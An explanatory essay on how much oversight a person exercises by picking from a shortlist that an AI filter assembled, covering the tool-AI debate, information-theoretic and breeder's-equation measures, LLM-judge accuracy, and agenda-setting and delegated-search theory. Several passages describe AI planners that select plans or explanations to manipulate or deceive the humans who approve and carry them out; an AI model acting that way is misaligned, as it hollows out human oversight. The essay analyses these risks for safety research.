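# Human choice from AI-filtered menus as a weak form of oversight

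## What it means to choose from a machine's menu

When a person chooses from a machine's menu, a computer system produces many candidate answers, plans or designs, discards most of them, and leaves the person to pick one of the few that remain. Map software works this way when it compares many routes and displays two or three. This matters to AI safety because people often count the pick as human oversight, reasoning that a person was in control because a person decided. Whether the person was in control depends a good deal on what the system did before presenting the options.

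### One plan out of a thousand

Suppose the manager of a small medical clinic asks an AI assistant for a plan to shorten waiting times, and the assistant drafts 1,000 plans. These form the *pool*, meaning all the candidates that the system generated or considered. The assistant scores and ranks the plans, drops 996 and shows four. The procedure that ranks the pool and decides which candidates appear is the *filter*. The four plans shown are the *menu*, or shortlist: open on two evenings a week, hire a nurse to sort phone calls by urgency, move booking online, or cut appointments from fifteen minutes to ten. The manager is the *chooser*. She dislikes the shorter appointments, doubts that she can staff the evenings, and chooses to hire the nurse.

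She wants a plan that is good by her own standard after the clinic has used it for a while. A plan's *true value* is how good it is in this sense, including whatever she cannot see when she chooses. If patients who speak little English give up on the phone line and stop coming, waiting times fall but the plan's true value is low. The assistant cannot compute true value, so it ranks plans by a *proxy*, a measurable score used in its place. Often the proxy comes from a *reward model*, a separate model that developers train on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. If the assistant had shown only its top plan, this would have been *best-of-n*, which means drawing n candidates (here 1,000) and keeping the one with the highest score. Showing four plans makes the selection by proxy slightly less strict.

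Let S(x) be the score of a plan x, J(x) the manager's judgement of it after reading, and V(x) its true value. The filter fills the menu with the four plans that have the highest S, and the manager picks the one with the highest J. Nobody observes V. Her pick can be expected to beat the top-scored plan only if J reflects something about V that S misses and the four plans differ in that respect. If all four had relied on the same faulty phone line, she could not have avoided the fault by judging carefully.

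The candidates can be plans or any other output, as when a user asks for a cover letter and picks from three drafts. They can also be trained models. For example, a company might train twenty versions of a customer-service model, use an automatic test to eliminate seventeen, and have a manager decide which of the other three to release. Or they can be prompts, the instructions people give a model, as when a program writes and tests several hundred wordings of an instruction and an engineer picks from the top five.

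### Veto, full inspection and writing one's own options

The manager's pick is supposed to ensure that no plan takes effect unless a person has preferred it, and to let her use knowledge the score leaves out, such as her trouble staffing evenings. Other arrangements are meant to do the same, but they differ in which outcomes she could bring about and how much she would learn.

| Power | What the person can bring about | What the person sees of the pool |
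|---|---|---|
| Veto over one proposal | That plan, or no plan | One plan |
| Choice from a menu of four | Any of the four; no plan, if the system permits refusal | Four plans |
| Inspection of the whole pool | Any of the 1,000, or no plan | All of it, low-ranked plans included |
| Writing one's own options | Any plan the person can think of and carry out | No machine-made pool is needed |

A menu with a "none of these" button gives the manager everything that a veto over the top plan would, plus three alternatives. Without the button, the comparison is less clear because she has more plans to pick from but loses the power to stop the process, which a simple veto would give her.

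The menu is strictly weaker than full inspection. If she read the whole pool, she could choose any plan on the menu or any of the 996 plans it leaves out. She could also check the filter. If she found a plan she much prefers at rank 300, she could infer that the score leaves out something she cares about, which she can't learn from four high-ranked plans. But at ten minutes a plan, reading the pool would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, which is why she wanted a filter.

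The menu limits her to plans the system generated, whereas writing her own would let her decide what to consider. The menu's plans may still be better, since she might think of two poor plans on her own and all four of the assistant's might beat them. There is also some evidence that combining a person's options with a system's can make performance worse. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task under levels of automation that treated generating, selecting and implementing options separately. When people and the system generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. A control simulation is very different from planning for a clinic, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding a "write your own" box to a menu must improve it.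 The experiment also bears on who should carry out the chosen option. Automating implementation helped most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, people who had not been involved in implementation recovered worse.

### The tool AI dispute

In 2012, a dispute began in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, over whether powerful AI systems could be kept safe by having them advise while people act. In May of that year, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a small research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

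Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps. As he described it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one in an easy-to-read form. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and see another. He represented tools and agents as two-line programs that differ only in the second line. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given data D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user. The summary includes A, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would give high values of P, so the user receives a menu rather than a single recommendation.

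Karnofsky thought the tool safer partly because neither line of its instructions tells it to maximise anything through what it displays. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user. He also believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a tool lets people examine and test a proposal before anything irreversible happens. He distinguished such a tool from "oracle AI", which he took to mean a system with its own goals that people confine to a box and question.

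The idea had appeared a year earlier, as a few lines of pseudocode, in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange between Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute. The program loops through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, works out how well that outcome serves the user's request, and reports the best action. The user can then add constraints and ask again. The clinic manager can likewise rule out phone lines and request four new plans, but only after she has noticed what is wrong with phone lines. Tallinn worried that somebody could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the system and carries out whatever comes back. He imagined one that asks which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but he thought the danger came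 from the user, and that the system would be safe in the hands of a well-meaning person who accepted checks from others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered the 2012 post within months. He pointed out that no program loops through all possible actions. Route planners take shortcuts, and a system for open-ended problems would find only the plans that its search method makes easy to find. In the clinic case, before the filter ranks anything, the pool of 1,000 already leaves out most of what the clinic could do.

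Yudkowsky also doubted that the reporting step was as harmless as it sounded. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but it based that recommendation on a search tree of billions of positions. A person given a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer cannot verify how the protein will fold. If designers require that the user understand the plan, the system has to select explanations by their effect on the user. If it scores them by the accuracy of the user's resulting beliefs, a hopeless prognosis can score well because the patient reads it and gives up, which helps make it come true. If it scores them by the final outcome, a false explanation that leads the user to the right action also scores well. In Yudkowsky's view, "just make suggestions" still lacked a safe mathematical specification. But he admitted that he had made little progress on stating precisely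 what a human's approval of an AI's suggestion adds.

Karnofsky's argument about trickery is strongest when the score does not depend on what the user thinks, as with the length of a route. A reward model differs because developers train it to predict human judgements, so a plan can score high by resembling plans that people approved before. In the extreme case, a search finds what alignment researchers call a siren world, a candidate that looks wonderful to the person judging it but is terrible.

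A further objection is that people who carry out a machine's plan become part of how the machine acts. The objection is clearest in a written conversation from September 2021 between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo asked about a planner that only writes its plans down for humans to look at. Yudkowsky replied, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" His example was a superintelligent system that designs microscopic machines. It might send DNA sequences straight to a synthesis laboratory, or people might read the sequences and retype them into an email to the laboratory. The laboratory makes the same molecules either way. If the system ranks plans by what will happen once people follow them, then the people and the laboratory are successive stages in turning its ranking into results.

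Ngo did not accept that this made the two designs equivalent. He argued that a planner which answers questions about hypothetical situations differs from an agent that pursues a goal in its own situation. He added that training might produce planners that spend 99% of their effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will execute the plan, especially if they may output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky thought 1% was already lethal in a system able to design such machines, but he granted that a planner confined to hypothetical problems would be noticeably less dangerous. Nate Soares, the moderator, anticipated the objection that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that it is, but answered that a single line of code connects the two, and that the danger comes from any search strong enough to find plans for very hard tasks. *What's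 Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly argues that the problem lies in how hard it is to specify a search for powerful plans that does not return deadly ones, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that makes decisions.

The retyping example supports a narrower conclusion than the objection's. Unlike a synthesis machine, people can refuse a plan and so keep it from taking effect through them. This protects only against plans they can recognise as bad. The clinic manager can tell whether she has staff for the evenings, but nobody can judge a new protein by reading its sequence. Approval of that plan therefore adds little beyond delay unless there is also an independent test.

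Eli, writing on the forum LessWrong, sketched a design close to the clinic case that tries to give the user more information to judge by. One module generates hundreds or perhaps millions of plans that would reach the user's goal. A model of the user ranks them, and the best go to an interface where the user can explore how each would play out over time, with warnings about the consequences most likely to upset them. Eli nearly wrote that the model should rank plans by how likely the user is to approve them, but changed this to how much the user will like them, because the first wording would reward deceiving the user. The change helps only partly, since predicted liking is also a proxy. The design also uses the same model to rank the plans and choose the warnings. Eli acknowledges that if the model is missing one of the user's preferences, a plan that violates it can reach the top of the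 list without a warning.

By 2016 Karnofsky had lost some of his confidence in tools. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises the shift, and Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. With reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, it seemed that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system arrives at its results. This directly weakens the original proposal, because a tool's second step is to summarise its calculation, and the summary is only as good as somebody's access to that calculation. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

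Others still argue for systems that inform but do not act. Wiblin (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system that models what is true and does not try to please or imitate people. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the old objection to it. If someone asks such a system how to cure cancer, it may answer with a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to work on cancer. A person who picked that plan from a menu would hand many later decisions to the agent.

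## How much one choice among a few options can change

Counting rejections is a crude way to measure how much a choice matters. In the clinic example, the assistant rejects 996 plans and the manager rejects three, which suggests that most of the selecting is over before she sees any plans. More useful measures are how much her choice narrows the possibilities, how far it shifts what the system would otherwise have produced, and how much better the resulting plan is.

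### Counting bits

One bit of selection halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If an AI narrows 1,000 plans to 4, it reduces the set by a factor of 250, which takes about 8 bits (log₂ 250 = 7.97). A manager who then picks one of the 4 contributes exactly 2 bits, about a fifth of the total of just under 10.

Yudkowsky used the same logarithm in *Measuring Optimization Power* to measure how much optimization an outcome reflects. He finds the probability that a randomly selected outcome would rank at least as high as the one achieved, then takes the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal. Reaching the 250th-best of 1,000 plans counts as 2 bits, and reaching the fourth-best counts as about 8.

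The manager's 2 bits are the upper limit of her influence. If she drew lots, she would still reduce four plans to one, but the result would not depend on which plan was good. But bits accumulate over repeated choices. If the assistant built each new menu around her last pick, five rounds of four options would give her 10 bits, enough to single out one plan in 1,024. That is a point in favour of Karnofsky's tool, whose user can change a setting and ask again.

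*How to measure optimisation power* raises an objection to measuring optimisation in bits, which show how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI's solution might take ten thousand more bits to find than a human's and be only slightly better. So although the manager's choice contributes a fifth of the bits, it may contribute more or less than a fifth of the benefit.

### How far selection moves the output

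Language model researchers usually measure the effect of selection by KL divergence, which compares the distribution of outputs after selection with the distribution before it. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each output, then average over the outputs that selection returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. If a system keeps sampling until an output falls in some chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single sample falls there. Insisting on an output from the top quarter therefore costs log 4 = 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. Best-of-4 is a looser form of selection. It returns something from the top quarter only 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), because sometimes all four draws are mediocre. The general bound for best-of-n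 is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The log n term is how far the output would have to move to guarantee a place in the top 1/n. The subtracted term, which approaches 1 as n grows, reflects that best-of-n gives no such guarantee. For n = 4 the bound is 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.64 nats (0.92 bits). For n = 1,000 it is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats (8.5 bits). By this measure, a person who picks the best of four random drafts moves the output about a ninth as far as a program that picks the best of 1,000. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 draws.

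*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2 = 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the system is unlikely to draw the same output twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound another way, using the statistics of ranked draws.

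A thousand long plans will rarely repeat word for word, so the formula's value of 5.91 nats should be close to the actual change in the distribution of texts. But if most of the plans are rewordings of a dozen ideas, selection changes the distribution of ideas by less than that.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single fresh draw, by the score used for selection, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For n = 4 that limit is 80%, since the fresh draw has one chance in five of scoring highest of the five.

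### The expected gain and the breeder's equation

To find out how much better the chosen plan is, one needs to know how good the chooser is and how much the options differ. If judgements and true values follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, then

expected gain = accuracy × spread × expected maximum of n normal draws

Accuracy is the correlation between the chooser's judgement and true value among the options, and spread is the standard deviation of their true values. The last factor is the average value of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives it as 1.03 for n = 4. It is 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000, so increasing the number of options 250-fold, from 4 to 1,000, only about triples the gain.

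To see where the formula comes from, suppose the manager reads four plans and picks the one she rates highest. On average, her rating of that plan is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean of her ratings. If her accuracy is 0.5, each standard deviation in her ratings corresponds to half a standard deviation in true value, so she gains about 0.5 standard deviations of true value over a random pick. If the four plans are equally good, the spread in true value is zero and she gains nothing, however carefully she reads.

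Plant and animal breeders have used this formula for decades, in work that goes back to Lush. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, write the breeder's equation as

ΔG = σₐ × i × r / L

where ΔG is the genetic gain per year, σₐ the spread of genetic value in the population, i the selection intensity, r the accuracy of selection and L the number of years in a breeding cycle. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* defines selection intensity as the gap between the selected group's average and the whole population's, in standard deviations of the measured trait. When a breeder keeps only the best of four, this is the 1.03 above. Dividing by L also makes sense for the clinic, where the manager's reading time is limited.

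Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied the equation to language models that rewrite their own instructions, score several rewrites on a small test and keep the best. They then tested the rewrites on questions not used in the selection. With a 16-item test, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its advantage on that test, depending on the setting. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the top-scoring option tends to be worse than its score. Across test sizes from 8 to 256 items, the normal model predicted these fractions with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, which is a reason to distrust it when the options include a possible catastrophe.

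### The filter and the chooser together

The same formula can divide the credit between the assistant and the manager. Suppose true value V across the pool of 1,000 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the filter's score S, on the same scale, correlates 0.7 with it. Then

V = 0.7 S + U

where U is everything about a plan's value that the score misses. U is independent of S. Its variance is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so its standard deviation is 0.71.

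The four highest of 1,000 normal draws are, on average, about 3.24, 2.95, 2.80 and 2.69. Their mean is 2.92, so the filter alone gives a plan picked at random from the menu an expected true value of 0.7 × 2.92 = 2.04.

Because the filter did not select on U, the four plans still differ in U as much as any four from the pool would. A manager who could judge U perfectly and picked the plan with the highest U would add 0.71 × 1.03 = 0.73. If her judgement had a correlation of 0.5 with U, she would add half that, about 0.37.

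| How the plan is chosen | Expected true value, in standard deviations above the pool's average |
|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 0 |
| Best of four random plans, with perfect judgement | 1.03 |
| At random from the menu | 2.04 |
| Top-scored plan, with no chooser | 2.27 |
| From the menu, by a judgement that correlates 0.5 with what the score missed | 2.41 |
| From the menu, by someone who sees perfectly what the score missed | 2.78 |
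| Best of all 1,000, with perfect judgement | 3.24 |

The top-scored plan is a more demanding comparison than a random pick from the menu, because it is what the clinic would get if the manager didn't choose. Its expected value is 0.7 × 3.24 = 2.27. If the manager's judgement correlates 0.5 with U, her choice is better by only 0.14 on average. If the correlation were below about 0.3 and she ignored the ranking, the clinic would do better on average without her. She can avoid that by giving the score some weight, which would raise her result to nearly 2.5 at a correlation of 0.5. But the menu must then show her the scores or the order, which can sway her judgement.

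These results depend on the assumed correlation of 0.7 between the filter's score and true value. If the correlation is only 0.3, a random pick from the menu is worth about 0.88. U, the part of true value that the filter misses, then has a standard deviation of 0.95, and a manager who sees U perfectly adds 0.98, more than the filter does. A person's choice therefore adds most when the filter is poor, as long as she can see what it misses.

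### Accuracy across all cases and accuracy within one menu

Using a chooser's general accuracy in the formula usually overstates how well she can choose from a filtered menu. The filter has already removed the options that are easy to reject, and those options raise her general accuracy.

Animal breeders know the problem because they often select in two stages. Jibrila, ten Napel and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the impact of preselection on subsequent single-step genomic BLUP evaluation*, simulated a breeding programme with 16,000 animals in each generation. For a weakly inherited trait, they first kept 10% of the males and 15% of the females, using genetic estimates that correlated 0.71 with true breeding value. A later evaluation of the animals they kept had an accuracy of 0.48, compared with 0.80 without the early selection. Part of the drop came from discarding the data on the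 rejected animals, but not all of it, because later accuracy was higher when the early selection was random. Total genetic gain fell only from 1.38 to 1.26 standard deviations, because the early selection had already produced much of the improvement.

The clinic manager's accuracy falls further within the menu if she makes the same mistakes as the score. Suppose her judgement correlates 0.7 with true value across the whole pool. If her errors are unrelated to the score's, the correlation within the menu is still about 0.59. If she attends to exactly the same features as the score, she knows nothing about U and can only confirm the ranking. Either kind of manager would have the same record on a random sample of plans.

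*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studies this difference in AI judges and illustrates it with four answers to one prompt, worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. A judge that gives all four the same score has to choose at random, which yields about 0.74 on average. That judge can still look accurate over many prompts if it gives high scores when all the answers are good and low scores when all are bad.

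In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Landesberg calls this share recovery. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Coarse scoring was part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and gave equal scores in two thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

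Five judges on a separate sample of 500 prompts showed the same gap.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are close to what the breeder's equation implies when it uses the within-menu correlation. A perfect judge has an accuracy of 1 and faces the same spread and the same four options, so recovery should equal that correlation.

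The results also depend on the difficulty of the test. When Landesberg included deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, though it was no better at telling apart similar answers, which are what a good filter leaves. In a pilot closer to the clinic case, in which one model wrote all four answers, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

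Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered. Asking GPT-5 which of two answers was better, instead of having it score each one separately, raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. The advantage did not hold for menus of four when Landesberg compared every pair and accounted for the computation used.

The judges in this study were AI models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well people would do. The distinction still applies to people, though. A clinic manager, for example, may know well which kinds of problem are hard to fix but be unable to rank four plans for fixing the same one.

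### When two bits matter a great deal

The worked figures all assume that the plans' values follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that three of the four plans are worth 2 each and the fourth, which would close the clinic, is worth −100. A random pick is worth (2 + 2 + 2 − 100)/4 = −23.5 on average. A manager who cannot rank the good plans but always recognises the terrible one gets 2, a gain of 25.5. Ruling out one option in four takes 0.42 bits but is worth far more than the 8 bits the filter used to assemble the menu.

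But she has to recognise the terrible plan very reliably. If she spots it four times in five and otherwise picks at random, her expected result is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−23.5) = −3.1, which is worse than an average plan from the pool.

Like bits, KL divergence measures the size of a shift in a system's outputs but not its harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a large shift can be harmless if the score remains accurate on the new outputs, while a small shift can concentrate outputs on a nearby flaw. If a dangerous kind of plan turns up once in 10,000 drafts and the score ranks it first, best-of-1,000 will return it nearly one time in ten. If the score ranks it last, best-of-1,000 will almost never return it, even though the bound on KL divergence is 5.91 nats in both cases.

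If all four plans on the menu are dangerous, the manager needs a "none of these" button to reject them all. Adding one raises her maximum influence only slightly, from 2 bits to 2.3.

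## The power of deciding which options are shown

A manager who correctly judges every plan on the menu can still end up with a poor plan, because she cannot pick one that the filter left out. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of power since the 1970s. They call whoever decides what others may vote on the agenda-setter, and their basic model assumes that voters perfectly understand the options they are given. Real choosers understand less and may not notice that anything is missing, but the assumption isolates the effect of leaving options out.

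### One offer and a fallback

Suppose the company that supplies the clinic's AI assistant also sells a phone-answering service by the hour. The manager would like 5 hours a day, and an hour too many bothers her as much as an hour too few, so she prefers whichever plan is closer to 5. The company wants to sell as many hours as it can, up to the 10 that the clinic is open. It sets the filter to show her a single plan, with 9.9 hours. If she refuses it, the clinic stays at 0.

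She accepts, because 9.9 hours is 4.9 hours from her ideal and 0 is 5 hours from it. This is the right choice, but it gains her only 0.1 out of a possible 5. The plan with 5 hours was in the pool, but she never saw it. A longer menu might not help. The company could show plans with 9.9, 9.92, 9.95 and 10 hours, and she would contribute her full 2 bits of selection and still end up with 9.9.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the model behind this example to explain local public spending. A body such as a school board proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The board wants the largest budget it can get and knows what the voters want. If a single chooser with symmetric preferences, like the manager, faces a fallback q and has a higher ideal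 m, she will accept any proposal from q up to just short of 2m − q, which is as far above her ideal as the fallback is below it.

| Hours if she refuses | Most the company can sell her | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 10 | almost 5 |
| 2 | just under 8 | almost 3 |
| 4 | just under 6 | almost 1 |
| 5 | 5 (she refuses any increase) | 0 |

A better fallback therefore helps the manager even if she never uses it. This led Romer and Rosenthal to the paradoxical conclusion that voters can be better off if the setter may impose some spending without asking them. If the clinic's contract let the company install 3 hours without asking, its next offer would have to stay below 7, which the manager would prefer to 9.9. But these limits all depend on her power to refuse. Without a "none of these" button, the company could sell her 10 hours whatever the fallback was.

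In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though its condition does not affect the best size for the new one. Romer and Rosenthal also proposed testing their model on Oregon school districts, which could levy a certain amount without a vote. That amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916. If the model was right, districts with a low 1916 figure should have been spending more, other things equal, because their voters faced a worse fallback, in many cases a budget of zero. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical test when they published.

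A rival proposer changes the result more than a better fallback does. If a second company offers 9 hours, the manager prefers that to 9.9. The first company can win her back with 8, and the undercutting continues until one of them offers 5, which the other cannot beat. This is the reasoning behind asking rival systems for menus, and it holds only if each rival gains from being picked and can offer the middle options. Two assistants whose filters share the same bias might both stop at 9.

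### When the setter has to guess

The company could offer 9.9 because it knew exactly what the manager would accept. Suppose instead that it thinks her ideal is equally likely to be 3 or 8 hours. If it offers only 10 hours, she accepts only if her ideal is 8, so it sells 5 hours on average. If it offers only 5.9, she accepts either way, so it sells 5.9. If it offers both plans, she takes 5.9 when her ideal is 3 and 10 when her ideal is 8, and the average sale rises to 7.95. So a setter who is uncertain about the chooser's ideal has a selfish reason to offer a menu.

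Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) showed in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the best menu for such a setter contains everything between the status quo and the setter's own ideal. The chooser then often gets exactly what she wants, and the setter loses most of its bargaining power. In the published version (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021), they add that the setter gives the chooser less discretion when their preferences are more aligned. A wide menu is therefore poor evidence that the setter shares the chooser's aims, since the setter may simply not know what she will accept. If an assistant had records of everything the manager has approved, the company would be much less uncertain about what the manager will accept.

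She might also hope to get a better offer by refusing and asking again. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) studied repeated offers from a setter who is unsure of the chooser's ideal and cannot promise what it will offer next. When both sides are patient, the chooser's private information largely removes the setter's power in some equilibria, while in others the setter does as well as if it could commit to its offers in advance. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether a "show me more" button would help her.

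### Setting a bar before the search

In all these cases the manager waits for an offer and accepts anything that beats the fallback. She would do better if the company knew beforehand that she would refuse anything above 5.5 hours, because it would then offer 5.5. The drawback of such a rule is that she must turn down 6 hours even if nothing better is available.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much a rule of this kind protects a chooser who cannot see the pool. In their main model, an agent draws n candidates at random from a known distribution. Each candidate has one value for the chooser and another for the agent. The chooser announces in advance which candidates she will accept. The agent then proposes the acceptable candidate it values most, and she sees only that one.

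Suppose the 1,000 plans in the clinic's pool are worth between 0 and 100 to the manager, spread evenly over that range. If she sets no rule, the company proposes the plan that earns it most. She then gets 50 on average if the company's earnings are unrelated to her values, and close to 0 if the plans that earn it most are worth least to her. Suppose instead she announces that she will accept only plans worth at least 99. The chance that none of the 1,000 qualifies is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, so she can expect about 99 even from a company that always proposes the worst plan she will accept. She would get 99.9 by reading the whole pool and taking the best.

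This example is kind to her. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's general result is that, for any distribution of non-negative values, a suitable bar secures at least half of what she would expect from picking the best of the same n candidates herself. The proof is short. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values of the plans to her, let M be the largest, and choose the bar θ so that M clears it with probability ½. (If several plans can have exactly the same value, the rule needs a small adjustment.) Write (xᵢ − θ)⁺ for the amount by which plan i exceeds the bar, or zero if it falls short. The best plan cannot exceed the bar by more than all these excesses added together, so

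E[M] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]

Half the time at least one plan clears the bar and she gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to her expected value. She also gets some of the excess. If plan i is the only one to clear the bar, the company has to propose it, and she receives its whole excess. The chance that none of the other plans clears the bar is at least ½, because the chance that none of the n plans does is already ½. It also does not depend on the value of plan i. The excesses therefore contribute at least half their sum, and

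her expected value ≥ ½ (θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]) ≥ ½ E[M]

To set the bar, she needs to know how many plans the assistant drew and how their values to her are distributed. She doesn't need to know what each plan is worth to the company, because the argument doesn't depend on the company's preferences.

The argument comes from a problem in which a gambler sees n random prizes one at a time and must take or discard each before seeing the next, while a prophet sees them all and takes the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees the gambler some fixed share of what the prophet gets. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that the gambler can secure half by taking the first prize above a single well-chosen threshold. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that delegated search has the same structure. If the plans are ordered from the company's favourite to its least favourite, the company proposes the first one that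 meets the manager's threshold, which is the one the gambler would take.

In general, no rule can guarantee the manager more than half of what she would get on average by reading every plan herself. In a simplified version of the worst case, nearly every plan is worth 1 to her, but one in 100,000 is worth 100, and the company likes those rare plans least. A pool of 1,000 plans contains a rare one about 1% of the time, so she would average about 2 by reading them all. If she accepts ordinary plans, the company proposes one and she gets 1. If she accepts only rare plans, she gets 100 about 1% of the time, for an average of about 1.

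The share rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the company's values are independent of hers and neither of them values two plans equally. If she can also see what the proposed plan is worth to the company, the share approaches 74.5% as the pool of plans grows. She then requires more value for herself from plans that are worth more to the company.

Asking for four plans does not improve on these guarantees. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that for any fixed procedure that turns the agent's message into a decision, some rule for accepting or rejecting a single proposal gives the same outcomes. If the manager promises to take the best of four, for example, the company can send its favourite with three worse plans. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) describes an exception in which the chooser knows exactly how many projects the agent has and can check them all with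 little effort, so she can demand to see every one. This approach fails if the number is uncertain or the agent can invent extra projects to fill the list.

Armstrong and Vickers also looked for the best rule in particular cases, whereas Kleinberg and Kleinberg looked for a guarantee across all of them. Armstrong and Vickers began with merger policy. A regulator might permit any merger that raises total welfare, meaning company profits plus benefits to consumers. But firms choose which merger to propose, and they pick the most profitable one the rule allows. A stricter rule that blocks any merger harmful to consumers can push firms towards an alternative with higher total welfare. If no alternative exists, the stricter rule blocks a merger that would have raised total welfare.

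They show that the chooser does better by refusing some worthwhile projects whenever the agent sometimes has more than one to choose from. She loses almost nothing by refusing a project that is barely worthwhile, and the agent's next choice may be much better for her. In one of their examples, the projects' values to the chooser are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the number of available projects varies around an average of μ. For the projects that the agent likes most, the best minimum value for her to require is μ/(4 + μ), which is 0.33 when the agent has two projects on average, 0.71 with ten and 0.93 with fifty. By the same logic, a manager should be stricter with an assistant that drafts 1,000 plans than with a colleague who thinks of three.

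The advice can reverse when searching takes effort from the agent. The chooser may then do better to permit some projects that are bad for her, so that the agent keeps looking. This matters less for software if the user can pay for a longer search.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The rule works only if the manager keeps to it. Suppose the company reports that nothing cleared the bar of 99 and that the best plan it found is worth 40. That plan is better than none, and Armstrong and Vickers point out that a chooser in this position may want to widen the permitted set. But if the company expects her to give in, it can withhold the better plans and wait, and she is back to accepting 9.9 hours.

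She also needs to know roughly how good the plans are. If their values are spread evenly up to 100, no plan meets a bar of 101. A bar of 50 gets her a plan worth about 75 if the company's preferences are unrelated to hers, and barely more than 50 if they are opposed. She could estimate the distribution by reading a random sample of plans. The best of 100 would be at about the 99th percentile on average, so she could use its value as the bar. Reading 100 plans would take about 17 hours, a tenth of the time needed for the whole pool. But the sample has to be random, and she cannot check that if the company draws it.

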